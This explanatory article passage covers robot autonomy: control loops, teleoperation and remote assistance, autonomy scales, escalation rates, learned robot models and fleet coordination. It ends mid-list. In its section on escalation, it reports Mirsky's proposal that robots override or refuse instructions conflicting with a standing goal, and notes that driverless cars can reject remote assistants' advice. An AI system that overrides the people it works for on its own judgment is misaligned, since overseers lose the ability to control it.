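# Robots that decide more for themselves, and the shrinking role of their human operators

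## Control loops and the places people hold in them

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, works out what to do and physically acts on them. For much of the history of robotics, a human operator made the decisions and the machine supplied strength, reach or precision. Delivery robots, driverless taxis, warehouse vehicles and drones now make many of those decisions themselves, and some exchange routine messages with other machines without a person reading or relaying them. People still choose the goals, handle cases the software cannot and, where they can, stop a machine that is going wrong.

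How much control those people hold depends on the decision, because a robot makes decisions on several timescales at once. Engineers treat each decision as a control loop, a repeated cycle in which a system senses, decides, acts and senses the result. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) describes the loop's standard parts. A sensor measures the actual value, and a controller subtracts that measurement from the reference, the value the system should reach. The difference is the error, and the controller sends a command meant to reduce it. In the paper's example, a spacecraft's solar panels should face the Sun. When the current from the panels drops, the controller turns the panel motor without involving anyone outside the loop. A fast loop generally keeps the error smaller than a slow one because a disturbance has less time to grow before the next correction.

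### One delivery robot, several loops

A small wheeled robot carrying groceries along city pavements might travel at 4 miles per hour, or 1.8 metres a second. MIT Technology Review's *Why sidewalk delivery robots still need safety drivers too* (2018) gave that speed for the robots of Starship Technologies, a delivery company.

The robot's innermost loop keeps the wheels turning at the right speed. In the design that *A Unified AI, Embedded, Simulation, and Mechanical Design Approach to an Autonomous Delivery Robot* (2025) describes, the main computer sends a commanded speed, encoders on the wheels measure the real one, and a controller adjusts the power to the motor according to the difference. The controller is of the common PID type, which adds up three terms:

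u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

Here u is the signal to the motor, e is the error in speed, and the three constants set how strongly the controller reacts to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. When the robot starts climbing a ramp, its wheels slow, e grows, and the controller gives the motor more power within a few cycles.

The next loop out keeps the robot from hitting things. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled sidewalk robot with a planner that runs 5 to 20 times a second. On each cycle the planner generates and scores 64 candidate paths from the latest sensor data, and the robot follows the best one until the next cycle. The next loop covers the choice of route, which the robot may revise every few minutes when it finds a pavement closed, and the one after that covers the choice of job. *CostNav* (2025), a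 benchmark for the economics of such robots, describes their working day. Orders arrive from merchants and delivery platforms, and for each accepted order the robot drives to the shop, waits outside while staff load it and then drives to the customer.

Each outer loop sets the reference for the loop nested inside it. The route gives the path planner a direction, and the path planner gives the motor controller a speed. In *4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), Albus gave figures for such a hierarchy for a US Army research programme. He assumed a vehicle speed of 10 metres a second, which is faster than a delivery robot, but the proportions still apply. The last column gives the nearest equivalent for the grocery robot.

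| Level | Plans reach ahead | New output every | Equivalent in the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servo | 0.05 seconds | 0.005 seconds | Wheel speed |
| Primitive | 0.5 seconds | 0.05 seconds | Steering and speed |
| Subsystem | 5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | A path clear of obstacles |
| Vehicle | 1 minute | 5 seconds | The next stretch of pavement or crossing |
| Section | 10 minutes | longer | The route |
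| Platoon | 2 hours | longer still | The next few orders |

Only the three lowest levels ran more or less completely on the Army's test vehicles, so the lower rows of the table describe what was planned. Even so, the vehicles regularly crossed more than a kilometre of rough ground without human intervention.

A slow model cannot directly run a fast control loop. Peng and colleagues paired their planner with a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text together, and had the model choose among candidate paths drawn on the camera picture. On about 2,000 difficult scenes, such as junctions and encounters with pedestrians, the model's choice lay on average 1.16 metres from the path a human teleoperator had driven, compared with 1.64 metres for the planner's own choice. On routine streets the model did worse than the planner. Each answer also took one to three seconds, and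 by then the robot had moved. So they used the old answer only as a preference among fresh candidates, weighted by exp(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the age of the answer and τ is typically three to five seconds. With τ at four seconds, an answer keeps 61% of its weight after two seconds and 14% after eight.

In simulation, this robot still succeeded in more than 80% of runs when answers came five seconds late, whereas a robot that simply kept to the last chosen path failed increasingly often once the delay passed two seconds. The simulation used a deliberately corrupted planner to isolate the effect of delay, so the 80% doesn't indicate how the robot would perform on the street. In the offline test, the model that chose best took a median of 8.1 seconds per answer, well outside the one-to-three-second range. Delay is still a constraint when a person answers remotely. In the two seconds a person might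 need to look at a picture and respond, the grocery robot travels 3.6 metres, roughly the width of a traffic lane.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation means fixed responses to expected conditions. The motor loop is a clear case, because its designers specified in advance how the controller reacts to every error. Deciding whether to pass a pushchair on the left or wait behind it is closer to autonomy, which means choosing among actions in conditions that nobody fully specified.

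The border between automation and autonomy is in dispute. The International Committee of the Red Cross gathered robotics experts in 2018, and its report, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), lists three grades. "Automatic" machines repeat prescribed actions whatever happens around them, "automated" ones adjust to feedback, and "autonomous" ones add some analysis of their own situation. The report also says that no clear technical line separates the last two, and that engineers now class as merely automated some systems they once called autonomous. Baker and colleagues use a sliding scale. They consider a robotic vacuum cleaner autonomous in choosing when and where to clean, but not in the cleaning itself, which any vacuum cleaner can do. Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, defined automation more broadly at a forum recorded in the National Academy of Engineering's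 *The Ethics of Automation* (2018). He included any device that does what a person did or could have done, such as the unmanned balloons with explosives that Austria sent against Venice in 1849.

Numbered scales of autonomy divide this continuum into steps. For a particular robot, it is usually more informative to name the control loop and say whether a person or the robot closes it.

### Where a person can sit

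Albus gave his architecture an operator interface at every level, through which a person could enter commands, override the software, pause it or switch modes. At the servo level, this mostly helps engineers with testing. No human can react 200 times a second, so in practice a person can only set the reference that the motor loop follows.

In teleoperation, the person is one loop further out and directly controls the robot's movements from a distance. An operator using the grocery robot's cameras steers it around the pushchair, while the motor controller holds the wheel speed. For road vehicles the usual term is remote driving, which the British standards body, BSI (2023), defines as performing the driving task in real time from beyond line of sight.

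In supervisory control, the person sets goals and handles exceptions while the machine runs the inner control loop. A supervisor might give the grocery robot an address, watch its progress on a map and take over if it heads for a flight of steps. One operator can move between these roles within a single mission. *Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023) describes an interface for rescue robots that lets the operator drive by gamepad, order a single action such as moving to a waypoint, or supervise a whole mission and confirm possible victims when the robot requests it.

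Remote assistance involves the person less. Someone at a distance responds to a robot's request for help or gives advice, and the robot keeps control of its movements. If a delivery van blocks the pavement, the grocery robot might stop and send a picture. The assistant might then mark a way round for the planner to check and follow. BSI stresses that this help responds to events and excludes immediate safety-critical intervention. AVSC (2023), an industry guide, also limits it to guidance without direct control.

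Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, covers seven driverless-vehicle companies and finds that Tesla's remote staff may take control and drive at up to 10 miles per hour, which is teleoperation. Waymo told Markey that some US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour to leave a traffic lane, but that this had never happened outside training, according to Reuters in *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Remote staff can also affect how a car drives by giving it advice. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote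 assistant.

A second set of terms describes whether the robot waits for a person and, if so, what it does meanwhile. Suppose the grocery robot reaches a kerb.

- **Human in the loop:** the robot waits for a person's decision or approval before it acts. It stays at the kerb until someone approves the crossing.
- **Human on the loop:** the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. It starts to cross, and the person can stop it.
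- **Human out of the loop:** the robot acts with no person able to intervene in time.

Nahavandi (2017) uses only the first two classes in *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots*, but acknowledges that an on-the-loop system becomes fully autonomous if its supervisor lets it finish alone. The third class is still worth keeping separate, because a person can have a screen and a stop button but no time to use them.

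The same robot can fall under all three at once. Nobody can intervene in its motor loop, a supervisor may be watching its route, and it may wait for approval before crossing a particular road. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They are in the loop when a car sends them a question and waits for the answer, but they are not on the loop between questions.

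### What a supervisor needs in order to intervene

According to the ICRC, a supervisor can intervene effectively only if they are aware of the situation, have enough time, and have a working way to take control or switch the system off.

Awareness means knowing what the robot is doing and what is around it at that moment. Video may look live but be seconds old, so Fabian and von Stryk show the frame rate and delay in the corner of each camera view. People are also worse at watching than designers tend to assume, even with a good picture.

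The time available must be long enough for the picture to reach the person, the person to decide and the command to travel back. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 4 metres during two 150-millisecond delays, not counting the time the person takes to decide. The companies that answered Markey's office reported average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. No federal standard limits these delays.

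The means of intervention can also fail. The emergency stop on the rescue robots' screen travels over an ordinary network, and Fabian and von Stryk advise using it only in non-critical situations because the signal may not arrive. The robots also have hardware stops that work independently of that software. Several driverless-car companies prepare for a lost link by having the car reach a minimal risk condition, the safest state it can reach by itself, typically by pulling over. Stopping is not always safe, and ICRC gives the examples of a car halting at speed on a busy highway and of aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air.

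### From the teleoperator to the remote assistant

In the 1950s, a remote operator typically stood behind a shielded window in a nuclear laboratory and moved a pair of handles. Mechanical arms on the other side copied the motion to manipulate radioactive material. The operator made every decision, down to the angle of the grip.

Distance made that arrangement unworkable. A radio signal takes more than two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, so an operator steering there by camera must make a small move, then wait to see the result. From the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, worked on the alternative that became known as supervisory control, and his 1992 book *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* is still a standard reference for it. Poor radio links led the military to a similar approach. In *4-D/RCS*, Albus (1997) expected unmanned ground vehicles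 to have 20 kilobytes a second or less for most of a mission, often with interruptions. He therefore required them to carry out their orders with or without contact with a supervisor.

The change took less than a decade for robots that travel on pavements. In January 2018, according to MIT Technology Review, Starship Technologies' robots could cross a road independently only half the time, and the company employed 100 remote operators. In 2026 the company claimed more than 125,000 road crossings a day "without active human supervision". That is its own count, and the wording does not rule out people on call.

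In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, and the cars' software could reject their advice. All seven companies that Markey's office asked refused to disclose how often their cars need this help.

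## How decisions pass from the operator to the robot

A published rate of help requests would show how often a driverless car still leaves decisions to people, but not how hard those decisions are or what happens when the car makes a wrong decision. A robot that takes over more of its operator's decisions is more autonomous in one sense, but "autonomy" also has several other meanings.

### Autonomous power

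Hellström's *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (2012) proposed a measure called autonomous power, which is the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions that an agent can perform on its own. Actions are how the agent affects the world. Interactions are how it senses its surroundings and adjusts to them, and decisions come from the algorithm that selects what to do. Hellström wanted to identify the military robots that people might one day blame for their acts, but the definition applies equally well to a grocery robot.

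Hellström needed the new term "autonomous power" because common definitions of autonomy are too broad. Franklin and Graesser's widely used 1997 definition covers any system that senses its environment and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda. They noted that a thermostat qualifies. Hellström adds the landmine, which needs no human help once buried. Its only sensor is a two-state trigger, its only action is exploding, and one rule connects them. He therefore calls the mine fully autonomous but low in autonomous power. A robot vacuum cleaner ranks high on his chart, while SWORDS, an armed ground robot that soldiers steered and fired by remote control, ranks low.

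A robot can gain autonomous power by making more decisions or higher-level ones. If the grocery robot starts crossing roads without approval, it makes more decisions itself. If it also starts judging whether a driver has slowed down to let it pass, it makes higher-level decisions. Hellström deliberately left the definition vague and placed the machines on his chart by intuition. People can use autonomous power to rank a landmine below a vacuum cleaner, but not to calculate that a software update made a robot 20% more autonomous.

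### Scales for dividing the work

Older scales are narrower and describe how a person and a computer divide a given decision. The best known is from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The middle column below follows the version in *Autonomy*, part of an online survey of human-robot interaction. The last column applies each level to the grocery robot at a kerb.

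| Level | What the computer does | At the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator looks, decides and drives |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | The screen lists every possible crossing point and the option to wait |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen shows two crossing points |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends the crossing on the left |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The robot crosses after a click |
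| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto | The robot crosses in five seconds unless someone objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The robot crosses and sends a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The crossing is in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it chooses to | The robot reports only crossings that its software rates as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The robot crosses |

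At level 5, the robot acts only if the operator approves, which keeps a human in the loop. At level 6, it acts unless the operator objects within five seconds. This puts the human on the loop, provided that is enough time to see the road and object. From level 7 to level 10, the robot need not take over any more decisions, but the operator knows less and less about the ones it makes.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, also divided the work into four functions, each of which can have its own degree of automation. These are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. At the kerb, the robot's cameras detect an approaching car, its software estimates when the car will arrive, a person or the software chooses whether to wait or go, and the motors carry out the choice. A company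 might automate everything except the choice. Listing the degree of automation for each function shows which ones still involve a person. Hellström points out that this list does not account for difficulty, because analysing an empty road and analysing a crowded junction can count as the same degree of automation.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a person drives with help that ranges from warnings to combined control of steering and speed. At level 3, the car drives itself under limited conditions, and the person must take over on request. A level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over inside its operating domain, which is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which it is approved to act by itself. A level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could. Baker and Phillips (2025) observe in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*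 that the scale covers only speed and steering, and that its official chart doesn't use the word "autonomy". A level 5 car may make the same types of decision as a level 4 car, but in more places.

Baker and Phillips proposed a similar scale for satellites. Suppose a satellite's battery begins to overheat.

- **Level 0:** the satellite switches to a safe mode, and people on the ground do all the diagnosis and send every command.
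- **Level 1:** it also sends the ground its own assessment of its condition.
- **Level 2:** it forecasts the risk and works out a remedy, but an operator must start it.
- **Level 3:** it applies the remedy without approval. If the fault calls for a change to the mission, such as dropping a night's photography, it submits a plan and waits.
- **Level 4:** it changes the mission plan itself and reports what it did.
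- **Level 5:** it sets the mission's parameters as well as its plans, reports on request, and people look in occasionally.

Decisions about the satellite's own survival pass to the machine first, and decisions about its purpose pass last. The messages between the ground and the spacecraft also change, according to a companion paper, *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025). At the bottom of the scale the ground sends detailed commands, and near the top the two sides exchange goals and strategies. From level 3 the spacecraft increasingly determines what they communicate about. The companion paper applies the same levels to whole groups of satellites and rejects Clough's earlier scheme for drones, in which each craft needed a fairly high level of autonomy before it could join a group. Baker and Phillips think a simple satellite can still do something important in a capable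 cluster.

### Why a count of decisions misleads

The number of decisions a machine makes alone is a poor measure of its autonomy, because simple devices would rank highest. A thermostat that checks the temperature every ten seconds decides 8,640 times a day whether to run the heating. The servo level in Albus's hierarchy makes 720,000 adjustments an hour, whether or not a teleoperator is steering. A grocery robot may decide only a few dozen times an hour whether to enter a road, but those are the decisions its operators worry about.

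Decisions therefore have to be weighed, most obviously by their consequences. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (Scharre, 2015) compares a landmine with a toaster. Both work by simple mechanical switches and run without human involvement once somebody has set them off, but the landmine is far more dangerous. Hellström's definition doesn't include consequences, so he plotted lethality on a separate axis of his chart.

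It also matters whether a mistake can be undone. A robot that turns into a dead end loses a few minutes and backs out, but one that rolls in front of a bus has no chance to correct the error. The same concern held back NASA's early Mars rovers, which could do more by themselves than NASA let them do, according to Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). Failure would have been so expensive that a sizeable team of engineers managed the rovers' movements in detail.

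Novelty is harder to define. The thermostat's designers foresaw every temperature it would encounter in a living room, so its thousands of decisions all follow from one they made in advance. Bradshaw and colleagues note that a home thermostat isn't built to work outdoors in Antarctica. It looks self-reliant in its intended conditions but has no fallback outside them. A delivery robot encounters unplanned situations far more often, and its software must then choose a response that no engineer specified.

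The consequence, reversibility and novelty of a decision have no accepted units, and a decision can rate high on one and low on another. A wheel controller that sticks at full power can kill someone even in a familiar situation. Adding the three into one score would hide the judgement about how much each should count. A regulator would learn more from a plain list of the decisions that passed from the operator to the robot, with the worst outcome of each.

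### The case against single numbers

Scharre, a former US Army infantryman who studied military robotics at a Washington think tank, argued that people use the word autonomy for three separate things. The first is the relationship between the machine and the person commanding it, which runs from in the loop to out of the loop. He also distinguishes the complexity of the machine and the type of decision it automates. A change in one need not change the others:

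- A company stops watching its grocery robots. The software and the task stay the same, but the human relationship has changed.
- Engineers replace a hand-written rule for avoiding pushchairs with a neural network. Complexity rises, while the supervisor and the task remain as they were.
- The company lets the robots cross main roads with the old software and the old supervisor. Only the type of decision has changed.

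A press release could describe any of these as "more autonomous". Scharre considered "full autonomy" meaningless for the same reason, since even the passenger of a self-driving car still chooses the destination. In 2015 he grouped self-driving cars with programmable thermostats as complex rule-based machines, and reserved "autonomous" for systems whose behaviour nobody could directly predict from their code. Driving software now relies heavily on learned models, so self-driving cars are closer to his second group.

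The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed many department-funded studies of numbered levels of autonomy and called the levels counter-productive in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force objected that they drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. It also thought they wrongly implied that intelligence comes in discrete steps and that a vehicle can stay on one step for a whole mission. The board preferred to assign each function to a person or a computer, and to vary the assignment with the phase of the mission and the rank of the person involved.

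Bradshaw and colleagues agreed and also criticized the ordering itself. They distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. The Mars rovers had more ability than freedom, which the paper calls under-reliance. A robot with plenty of freedom and little ability is a case of over-trust. A single scale cannot be used to rank one of these machines above the other.

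*Autonomy* cites Miller and Parasuraman for the view that a level makes most sense for a single subtask, and that a level for a whole system is an average. Suppose the grocery robot operates at level 10 for wheel speed, level 10 for avoiding obstacles, level 5 for crossing roads and level 1 for choosing which orders to accept. Its average is 6.5, which falls between level 6 (a veto period) and level 7 (a report after the fact), but the robot uses neither for any of the four tasks.

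These objections concern the use of scales in design, and most people who still publish scales intend them for other purposes. Baker and Phillips offer theirs for explaining satellites to lawmakers and the public, and admit that it leaves out the complexity of the machine, its surroundings and its task. A six-step scale can be adequate for that purpose, but an engineer deciding what happens at the kerb, or an investigator working out who decided what, needs the breakdown by function.

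### More decisions, same number of calls

A company can report that its robots take 99% of decisions alone and still employ as many people to answer them as before. Let D be the number of decisions a robot faces in an hour, counting only those that a person might otherwise take, and let e be the fraction that it escalates, or passes to a person. Then

calls per hour = D × e

and the robot takes D × (1 − e) decisions by itself.

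| Decisions an hour (D) | Escalated (e) | Taken by the robot | Robot's share | Calls an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 90 | 90% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 990 | 99% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 995 | 99.5% | 5 |

Between the first row and the second, the robot goes from making 90% of decisions alone to making 99%, and the number it makes alone rises elevenfold. It still calls a person every six minutes on average, because D grew by the same factor as e shrank. Calls become less frequent only if e shrinks faster than D grows. D tends to grow when a company sends its robots to busier streets, runs them faster or gives them more kinds of work, which companies do once the easy cases go well.

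The calls may also get harder. If software learns to handle blocked pavements but operators still handle police cordons, the average call might go from one minute to three, and ten calls an hour would then take up half of an operator's time. The number of robots one person can look after depends on how much time the calls take.

*MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 field test in which one operator and five different robots carried out a simulated search for resources on the Moon. The robots could generate and share out their own tasks, carry out tasks the operator set, or be driven directly, and the operator could switch them between these modes at any time. The team completed 82.3% of its assigned tasks even though one robot failed completely. Its autonomy ratio was 86%, yet the operator's workload was still 78.2%. Oberacker and colleagues reasonably describe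 that workload as low for five robots, but the operator would have little capacity for a sixth. A single experiment with one operator can't establish how these figures would change with a larger team.

The fraction e also has a weakness, because the robot often sets it by deciding when to call a person. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, places this power at level 3 of a six-step scale for artificial agents. Her example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound alone but calls the surgeon if it meets unexpected bleeding. It can call only about bleeding it notices. Suppose 20 of a robot's 1,000 hourly decisions need a person and it recognises 10 of them. Its escalation rate is 1%, which looks excellent, but it makes the other 10 decisions without help. A robot that recognised none would have a rate of zero, which would look even better. The rate indicates competence only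 when someone also counts the cases the robot should have passed on.

Even when a robot calls a person for help, that person does not always have the final say. Mirsky wants robots to refuse some instructions, as a guide dog refuses to lead its owner into traffic. In her procedure, the robot has a standing goal, such as keeping its user safe. It interprets each instruction, infers how the user means to carry it out, and checks whether that plan conflicts with the standing goal. If it does, the robot can ask for clarification, propose an alternative or override the instruction. Waymo's cars already have a limited form of this power, because they can reject a remote assistant's advice.

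### From written rules to learned movements

D could grow mainly because engineers no longer had to write down every decision. In a rule-based robot, a programmer lists the conditions the machine can detect and the response to each. The robot might stop if its distance sensor reads less than half a metre, or try the left side if its path stays blocked for ten seconds. Such rules are easy to inspect and work well where the surroundings hardly change, but they fail in situations the programmer left out. Much of industry still works this way. Paul Miller, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro in *Will autonomous robotics leap forward in 2026?* that most physical automation in factories and logistics isn't autonomous at all. A person controls it remotely, or it follows a laboriously programmed sequence with little ability to deviate.

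Learned perception let programmers write rules about objects they could not define in code. No one can write a reliable rule that picks out a pushchair from millions of pixel values, so engineers show a neural network many labelled pictures and adjust its internal weights until its labels match. The programmer can then write "if there is a pushchair ahead, slow down". In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the machine has taken over a large part of the analysis, while the choice of action still follows a written rule or a conventional planner. Peng and colleagues' sidewalk robot goes a little further by using a vision-language model to choose among a planner's paths.

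A vision-language-action model removes most of that remaining structure. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and produces the movements directly. Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (2023) introduced the name and a simple method. The researchers started with a model already trained on images and text from the web. They divided each component of a robot arm's movement (shift in three directions, rotation about three axes and gripper opening) into 256 steps, so a short string of numbers could describe any small movement. They then trained the model to produce those strings as if they were words. Each string moves the arm slightly, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

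The training is mostly imitation. A person performs the task through the robot, and the computer records what the cameras saw and what the person made the robot do. Training then adjusts the model's weights θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

maximise Σ log p(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ; θ)

where aₜ is the person's action at moment t, oₜ is what the robot's cameras and joint sensors recorded just before it, and ℓ is the instruction. Nobody writes a rule for cups. The model's answer to an unfamiliar cup depends on its resemblance to what it met in the demonstrations and on the web. Miller's example is a banana. Engineers once had to code how to grasp a soft, yellow, curved object, and now they can tell the robot to pick up the banana.

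In about 6,000 trials, Google DeepMind found that RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in situations absent from its robot training data, compared with 32% for its predecessor. The tasks were short, such as picking up or moving a named object. The *Gemini Robotics* technical report (2025), also from Google DeepMind, covers six much longer tasks, including folding an origami fox and packing a lunch box. After further training on 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each task, the model succeeded in 79% of attempts on average. Packing the lunch box takes more than two minutes, and the model succeeded every time.

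Google measured its own model in both cases, and the average combines tasks with very different results. Small samples add to the uncertainty. If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, or 80%, its true success rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. Toyota Research Institute took unusual care with its measurements in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). It ran about 1,800 real-world trials of models that also turn images and instructions into movements, in random order and without telling the evaluators which model they were watching. Models already trained on many tasks learned new ones with a fraction of the data needed by a model trained from scratch. This is good evidence that the method makes new skills easier to add, but it doesn't show that a robot can work unsupervised. A machine that does a two-minute job 30 times an hour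 with 95% success still fails more than once an hour on average.

Research on how people get on with such robots is less settled. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies that combined language models with robots and tested them with users. It describes the work as largely exploratory, with experimental set-ups and measures that varied widely between studies. A success rate from one study therefore can't be compared directly with a rate from another.

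### People behind the humanoids

Humanoid robots attract the boldest claims of autonomy, but several of their best-known demonstrations relied on operators out of view. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers spotted an operator's hand at the edge of the picture, moving in step with the robot's, and Musk then wrote that Optimus could not yet fold shirts autonomously. That October, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event near Los Angeles. Bloomberg later reported that staff had remotely controlled some of what the robots did.

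Viewers can't easily detect this, because the motion looks the same whether a neural network or a person in a headset controls it, and a short film doesn't show how many attempts came before. In the calculation above, the robot would appear never to call for help, even though a person is making nearly all the decisions that matter. Evidence of autonomy would have to include who or what controlled each movement, how many attempts the film-makers discarded and whether anyone could step in.

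1X, a maker of household humanoids, was more open. When it began taking orders for its $20,000 NEO robot in October 2025, it let Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal try one. An employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot for every chore she saw it do. Fetching a bottle of water took about a minute, and putting three items in a dishwasher took five. The demonstration showed that the hardware could do housework slowly under human control, but it gave little evidence of what the software could do. Because the field changes a lot in a year, the demonstration is also weak evidence about the robots of late 2026.

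Teleoperation also produces training data, a use that will probably outlast the staged demonstrations. Language models can learn from the enormous quantity of text that already exists, but there are few recordings of a robot's joints during housework, so companies pay people to produce them. In 2024 Tesla advertised for workers to walk around in motion-capture suits and headsets for hours a day to collect data for Optimus. Remote operators also correct robots that have already learned a task. *π\*0.6* (2025), from the San Francisco robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a method in which the robot works alone, an expert takes over by teleoperation when it goes wrong, and the model then trains on the corrections and on its own successes and failures. The company reported that on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso, the method more than doubled the jobs completed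 per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

When an escalation is handled this way, the operator's answer rescues the job and also becomes an example for the next version of the model. 1X planned to do the same in people's homes. If an owner wanted a chore that NEO hadn't learned, a remote employee would do it through the robot, and the recording would help train the software to do the chore without the employee.

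## How robots coordinate without a person relaying messages

Robots that share a warehouse, a road or a stretch of sky have to divide up the work and keep out of one another's way. Dispatchers and traffic controllers traditionally arranged this by talking to each driver or pilot. Many fleets now use machine-to-machine communication, in which the robots send these messages to one another and act on them directly.

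### What the messages contain

Suppose several grocery robots serve the same streets. They might send five kinds of message, either to each other or to a central computer.

| Message | Example | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Coordinates and speed, every second | Tracks the robot as a moving object |
| Intended path | The next 30 metres of the route | Plans around it |
| Task bid | "I can collect this order in 4 minutes" | Compares it with other bids |
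| Right of way | A request for a narrow passage from 10:04:10 to 10:04:25 | Grants or refuses it |
| Fault | A jammed wheel, and where the robot stopped | Reassigns the order and reroutes other robots |

Even a simple position report affects how other robots plan. In Oberacker and colleagues' simulated Moon mission, each robot used these reports to delete its teammates from its map of obstacles, because it would otherwise have treated them as part of the terrain. The robots also passed work to one another. Fast scouts detected rocks and proposed them as targets, the operator judged which were scientifically interesting, and slower robots with spectrometers measured them.

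### A central manager or a network of peers

A central fleet manager collects every robot's reports and sends back orders. It can plan for the whole fleet because it has all the information, but the robots depend on their connection to it. In a peer network, each robot decides for itself based on the messages it receives.

The choice of radio network affects how well robots can coordinate. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a military swarm of more than 250 small air and ground vehicles connected by a mesh network, in which each vehicle can exchange messages directly with its neighbours and relay messages for others. A rival system, CCAST, sent everything through central access points. Its developers found that neighbouring robots could exchange messages only while both had a working link to an access point, which buildings often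 blocked, and that this increased the risk of collisions.

Prabhakar, Abraham and colleagues (2020), in *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control*, tested a method of searching an area without a central planner. An operator shades a map to show where the robots should spend their time. Each robot then plans its own path to reduce the error

E = q Σ Λₖ(cₖ − φₖ)²

The numbers φₖ encode the shaded map, and the numbers cₖ encode where the robots have been and intend to go, averaged over the team. The weights Λₖ make broad patterns count more than fine detail, and q sets the overall scale. The robots need to exchange only their cₖ values.

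For example, the operator might want equal time in the western and eastern halves of a field. Robot 1 plans to spend 80% of its time in the west and robot 2 plans 20%. The team average is 50%, so neither needs to change its plan. If robot 1 loses contact, it can use only its own 80% figure, so it heads east to even out its time, over ground that robot 2 may already have covered. The search continues, but some of the driving is wasted.

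Prabhakar and colleagues tested the method in the field on four rovers. The rovers planned without a central controller, but they communicated through an LTE base station, as mobile phones do, according to *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022). Losing that station would have cut off all four at once, though each could have carried on searching by itself.

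Oberacker and colleagues combined the two approaches. A central list at mission control held every objective. Each robot calculated how useful it would be for each one, broadcast the results and claimed its next objective from the list.

### Auctions for tasks

The contract net, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980, is an early and still influential way to share out tasks. A manager, which can be a central computer or another robot, announces a task, the equipment it requires and a deadline for bids. Each suitable robot estimates what the task would use, such as minutes or battery charge, and sends that estimate as its bid. The manager awards the task to the lowest bidder, which does the work and reports the result. A winner can also split the task and auction the parts.

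A simple auction can assign tasks poorly even when every bid is accurate. Suppose two robots bid for two tasks and each can take only one.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Robot 2 | 5 | 12 |

The manager awards the lowest bid first, which is robot 1's bid of 4 for task A. That leaves robot 2 to do task B for 12, for a total of 16. If robot 1 did B and robot 2 did A, the total would be 6 + 5 = 11.

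The loss comes from the differences between bids, so it doesn't appear in any single bid. Robot 1's bid for B is only 2 higher than its bid for A, while robot 2's is 7 higher. A dispatcher looking at the whole table of bids might notice this, but nobody looks at it before the tasks are awarded. A log that records only winning bids wouldn't show the loss afterwards either.

When each robot takes one task, a central computer can find the best assignment quickly, even for hundreds of robots. The problem becomes much harder when robots do several tasks in a row, because the distance a robot must travel to each task depends on where it finished the previous one. Oberacker and colleagues argue that full optimisation becomes infeasible as the number of robots and targets grows, and that it adapts poorly when robots discover new targets during a mission. In such conditions, an auction may work better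 because it assigns tasks before an optimal plan would be ready, though with some waste.

The consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How published in 2009, removes the auctioneer. It alternates between two phases:

1. Each robot builds a bundle of tasks, repeatedly adding whichever remaining task gives it the greatest extra score.
2. Neighbouring robots exchange lists of the best bid they know for each task and who made it. A robot that finds a higher bid gives up that task, along with every task it added afterwards, because those scores assumed that it would do the lost task first.

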